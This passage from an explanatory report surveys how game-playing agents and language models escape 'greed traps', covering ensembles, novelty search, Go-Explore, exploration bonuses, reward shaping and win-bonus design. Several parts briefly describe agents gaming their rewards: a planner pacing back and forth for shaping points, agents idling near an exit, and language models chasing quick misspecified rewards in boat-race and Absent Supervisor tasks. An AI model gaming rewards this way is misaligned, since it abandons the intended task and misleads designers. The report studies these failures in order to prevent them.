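The thesis ranks ensembles in the top three places on the deceptive games, but in its own figures adrienctx (73.6 percent) scored slightly higher than the third-placed ensemble (73.5 percent). The parallel ensemble also broke the competition's rule against running several threads at once.

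Winning is a poor measure of success in a greed trap, because an agent can win early and miss the higher score. On DeceptiCoins, where both paths end in a win, the two-voice ensemble won more often than plain OLETS but scored less. The ensembles are good at games where winning requires a sacrifice, but there is little evidence that they pass up an early win for a higher score.

The design of the exploring voice may explain why. Guerrero-Romero and colleagues' original exploration goal penalised winning, presumably because a win ends the exploration. Anderson and colleagues changed it to reward winning, so both voices favoured the exit. Restoring the penalty for the exploring voice alone would be an easy test of this explanation.

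An ensemble's performance also depends on how each voice's ratings are scaled. When Anderson had each voice rate every action and added up the ratings, the win rate over all games fell from 59.1 to 35.7 percent. He suspects the ratings were badly balanced, so that one voice's ratings outweighed the other's.

### Rewarding a learning agent for new behaviour

Novelty search replaces the reward with a measure of how different the agent's behaviour is from anything it has done before. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined it with evolution strategies, a training method that tries many slightly altered copies of a neural network and shifts the network towards the better ones. It works as follows:

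1. Describe what a policy did with a few numbers, such as the place where a simulated walker ended up.
2. Calculate its novelty, which is the average distance to the most similar behaviours in an archive of earlier ones.
3. Shift the network towards the altered copies with the highest novelty.
4. Add the new policy's behaviour to the archive and repeat.

Suppose earlier walkers stopped after 0, 1 and 2 metres, and a new walker's novelty is the average distance from its stopping point to the two nearest earlier ones. A walker that stops at 2 metres has a novelty of 0.5, while one that stops at 6 metres has a novelty of 4.5. As the archive fills, familiar behaviour gets lower novelty scores.

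Conti and colleagues rewarded a simulated humanoid for moving forwards and placed a three-sided enclosure in its way. When trained with ordinary evolution strategies, the humanoid walked into the enclosure and stayed there in all ten runs. Novelty search kept it out of the enclosure, but it made slow progress because that method does not use the reward.

Two methods that combine reward and novelty did better. One weights them equally. The other starts with reward alone, gives novelty more weight whenever progress stalls, and shifts back when the reward improves. This adaptive method also walked into the enclosure at first, but it escaped and earned the most.

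The Atari game Seaquest contains a natural greed trap. The player's submarine must come up for air, which means giving up the points it could earn by shooting fish. The table gives median scores over five runs on this game and three others.

| Game | Reward only | Novelty only | Equal weight | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 |
| Frostbite | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 |
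| Alien | 3,284 | 1,125 | 2,186 | 4,846 |
| Zaxxon | 9,885 | 1,762 | 6,723 | 7,303 |

When trained on reward alone, the agent sank to the bottom, shot fish and never surfaced. With novelty search, it learned to surface in all five runs but was poor at shooting. With an equal mixture of reward and novelty, it learned to surface and shoot. The adaptive method failed because it changed the weight on reward by only 0.05 every 50 generations, so reward still had at least 80 percent of the weight after 200 generations. Changing the weight every ten generations fixed the problem.

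On Alien and Zaxxon, where evolution strategies had not settled on a poor strategy early, the equal mixture scored about a third less than reward alone. The adaptive method avoided that drop on Alien but not on Zaxxon.

Whether novelty search helps depends on how the designer describes behaviour. If a Wafer Thin Mints player is described only by its final position, leaving with no mints and leaving with nine count as the same behaviour, so novelty search doesn't favour the second. For Atari, Conti and colleagues compared the game's entire memory at every step, which made longer episodes count as more novel. That would discourage an early exit, but it would also reward playing slowly in games where speed matters.

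### Returning to promising places before exploring

Go-Explore takes a different approach, which is to remember every promising place and go back there before trying anything new. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that other methods fail for two reasons. They lose track of places worth exploring from, and their own random moves stop them from getting back there. The algorithm avoids both:

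1. Group similar states into cells, for example by shrinking the screen image, and start an archive with the first cell.
2. Pick a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones such as those it has rarely visited.
3. Return to that cell, usually by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
4. Explore from there with random actions.
5. Add any new cells to the archive. If a known cell comes up again by a higher-scoring or shorter route, keep the better route.
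6. When the search is over, train a policy to imitate the best routes in a version of the game with added randomness.

An early reward does little harm here, because the search is no less likely to return to other places after it finds an exit. In the earlier example with ten two-way choices, an agent that always starts from the beginning needs about 1,000 attempts on average to get them all right. An agent that always resumes from the furthest point it has reached needs about 20, if a wrong choice ends the episode.

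The Atari game Pitfall's rewards are misleading because the player loses points for hitting obstacles long before finding most of the treasure. Under the same test conditions, Go-Explore scored 6,954, compared with 0 for earlier methods and 6,463 for an average human. Its score rose to 102,571 when its cells, which group similar game states, recorded the player's room and position instead of a shrunken image.

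The search takes little computation compared with the last step, training a robust policy. Ecoffet and colleagues found high-scoring routes for all 55 Atari games they tried, but trained robust policies for only 11 because of the computation required. Restoring a saved state also requires a simulator, although they developed a version that returns to the state by following a learned policy.

Go-Explore's rule for replacing routes could also make it discard the better plan in a game like Invest. An agent that has just given points to a banker is in the same place as before but has a lower score. If the cells record only position, Go-Explore will keep the route without the investment, unless a single burst of exploration is long enough to include the repayment. Cells that also recorded outstanding investments would avoid this.

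### Exploration bonuses and how they go wrong

Exploration bonuses keep the ordinary reward and add to it. A count-based method might work like this:

1. Count the number of visits, N, to each state or group of similar states.
2. Each time the agent enters a state, add β/√N to its reward, where β sets the size of the bonus.
3. Train the agent on the total.

With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. An agent that has taken a one-point exit 100 times would get 1.1 for taking it again. If staying leads through three states it has visited only four times each, the bonuses there total about 1.5, so the agent has a reason to keep practising.

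Curiosity methods replace the count with a model's error in predicting what the agent will see next, on the assumption that predictions are worse in unfamiliar places.

Such bonuses were the dominant approach to games with rare rewards. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the algorithm of that name, methods that used them did better than methods that didn't, but still struggled on Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues later compared Go-Explore with a count-based bonus on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf and got no reward until it succeeded. The count-based agent used the same cells as Go-Explore and trained for 50 times as long, but it never earned the reward. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves, and the policies trained on those routes succeeded in 99 percent of trials.

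Curiosity can itself be a trap. A curious agent may stay and watch something random, such as a screen of static, because its prediction error there never disappears. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In Wafer Thin Mints, the waiter who drops mints at random would be a steady source of surprise. An agent that stayed near him wouldn't leave too early, but it might well have to eat a tenth mint.

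A count-based bonus is less vulnerable to randomness when there are few states, because the bonus fades as the agent revisits them. In a very large level, however, the agent always has somewhere new to go, so the bonus persists. The ensembles' losses on Plaqueattack show how much this can hurt performance.

### Exploration by language models

Language models have the same difficulty, at least the slightly older ones that most of these studies tested. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) measured models' exploration separately from the reward they collected. The models kept returning to states they knew and concentrated on the first high-reward areas they found.

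In *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, Kim and Hwang (2025) adapted Go-Explore to text adventures. Their program keeps the highest-scoring attempts and uses a language model to assign two values to important states: the score reached from there so far, and the score that might be possible if the agent got past whatever stopped it. The program returns to a promising state by replaying the earlier moves, then tries several continuations and compares them.

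In the game Zork1, for instance, a troll stops an agent that has no sword. Taking the sword earns nothing at the time, but comparing several attempts reveals its value. With 1,000 moves per game, the method scored about as well as the best reinforcement-learning agents, which needed 100 to 800 times as many moves. Replaying moves works only if the game responds the same way each time.

Training can also teach models to explore. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) mixed ordinary tasks with runs that had no task, usually one for every five ordinary runs, and rewarded the model in those runs for how much of the environment it discovered. Models trained this way consistently did better when they had time to explore before a task, while those trained only on tasks mostly gained little from that time or did worse.

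Prompts take fewer resources, but may not help in a greed trap. *DORA Explorer* (2026) asks the model at each step whether to be greedy or explore, and tells it to explore only if it is stuck in a loop or unsure what to do. Qwen2.5 7B chose to explore in 5 to 68 percent of steps, depending on the environment. A model that can see an exit is not stuck or unsure, so these instructions would lead it to take the exit immediately.

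A model may also find a better option and not use it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted solutions in the environments of several agent benchmarks. In one benchmark, gpt-oss-120b found the documentation for the solution in 97.54 percent of runs but used the solution in only 0.53 percent. The available tools, the amount of reasoning and the prompt all affected how often models followed up on what they found.

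Çağatan and Zhao report that exploration prompts and a training bonus for varied choices did not stop their models from settling on quick rewards. This result is weak evidence against exploration, because the rewards in the boat race and Absent Supervisor are misspecified, and better exploration can't correct that.

Telling a model the goal helped more. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its score on the designers' hidden measure rose from −9 to 22. The reasoning version of the same model scored 48 without that instruction.

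### Adding guidance without changing the best policy

A designer can also add rewards that lead the agent along the longer route. As the planner that walked back and forth for 0.1 points showed, such guidance can become a new goal. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which is a number for how promising the state is. For each move from s to the next state s′, the agent gets an extra reward of

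F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode of T steps, with the usual discounting:

- first step: γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)
- second step: γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)
- and so on, up to the last step: γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))

The potentials between the first and the last each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving a total of γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If every terminal state has zero potential, only −Φ(s_0) remains. That is the same for every policy from a given start, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

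If a terminal state has a different potential, the order can change. Suppose the exit has a potential of 10 and γ is 0.99. Leaving the corridor after 4 steps then adds 9.61 to the return, while leaving after 22 steps adds 8.02. This is in effect a second win bonus, which is larger the earlier the agent leaves. Similarly, if a state where time runs out keeps a high potential, the agent can increase its return by standing next to the exit until the game ends.

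The guide that gave 0.1 points for each step towards the exit is easy to repair. If rewards aren't discounted, the designer can set the potential to −0.1 times the distance to the exit. A step towards the exit still adds 0.1 points, but a step away now subtracts 0.1, so walking back and forth gains nothing.

Reward shaping can have the same effect on a planner as crediting a reachable win. Without discounting, the shaping rewards over the planner's lookahead add up to the potential of the last state it examines minus the potential of the current state. If a state's potential is the value of the win still reachable from it, the planner no longer undervalues an unfinished game.

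Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so it can't repair a reward that makes leaving early the best policy. It also doesn't guarantee that a limited agent will find the best policy any sooner, and the effective-horizon experiments showed that its effect on training time is hard to predict.

A poor guide can create its own trap. In CamelRace, a GVGAI racing game, an agent that looks one step ahead and prefers to be near the exit won 120 of 150 runs, compared with 21 for OLETS. According to Anderson and colleagues, it did well on the first four levels but got stuck on the fifth, where a wall stood between it and the exit.

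### Changing the win bonus or the exit

The simplest change is to make a win worth less. In the corridor, the planner that looks four steps ahead can detect at most four mints, so it stays if a win is worth less than four points. It then eats all nine mints, but it ends up 13 steps from the exit, which is too far away for it to detect, so it may never get back to win.

A small win bonus also makes risks more attractive. For the agent with two mints and seven to go, the highest acceptable risk of dying is 37 percent if a win is worth ten points and 78 percent if it is worth nothing. In games where points reappear, such as CoastRunners, an agent with a small win bonus may keep collecting them and never finish.

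Another option is to keep the exit shut until the player has eaten nine mints or a certain time has passed. This could help a lot, since far more planners in the 2018 experiment reached nine points when there was no exit. But it changes the task, not the agent, so a planner will leave early again as soon as the exit is open from the start. A learning agent might keep the habit of eating first, but it might also have learned to ignore an open exit when staying is dangerous.

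A designer can also keep wins and points separate instead of adding them together. The agent then estimates each plan's chance of eventually winning and its expected score. Suppose leaving now guarantees a win with two points, while staying gives a 99 percent chance of a win with nine. An agent that always puts winning first will leave, but one told to maximise points as long as its chance of winning is at least 95 percent will stay. The designer sets the acceptable risk directly, without guessing how many points a win is worth.

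Separation doesn't help if the estimates are bad. A planner with a short lookahead that counts only the wins inside its simulations will estimate a zero chance of winning any game they don't finish, so it will still leave. It needs some way to estimate wins beyond its lookahead.

### Can any remedy work everywhere?

A general objection to all these remedies comes from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It shows that all search methods that never repeat a trial perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose three closed boxes each hold either one point or nothing, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Finding a point in the first box gives no information about the other two, so no rule for choosing the next box is better than any other.

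Bontrager and colleagues use the theorem to explain why any shortcut leaves an agent open to some trap. For example, an agent that remembers the exit fails when exits close, and one that seeks new places fails when the goal is near where it started.

The usual reply is that real tasks are not an even sample of all possible ones. In most problems the theorem averages over, rewards follow no pattern, so there is nothing to learn. In games people design, exits usually stay in place and the rules rarely change mid-game. Random play identified the best actions in two-thirds of the benchmark tasks described earlier, which would be very unlikely if their rewards had no pattern. A remedy can therefore improve an agent across the tasks people set, even though it must do worse on others.

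This reply is weaker when someone chooses the tasks to defeat the agent, as the designers of deceptive games do. Anderson argues that ensembles help somewhat, because a problem that misleads one voice is unlikely to mislead them all. Results from SisterSaviour support this, but in Plaqueattack, which nobody designed as a trap, one misguided voice cut the win rate from 96 to 30 percent.
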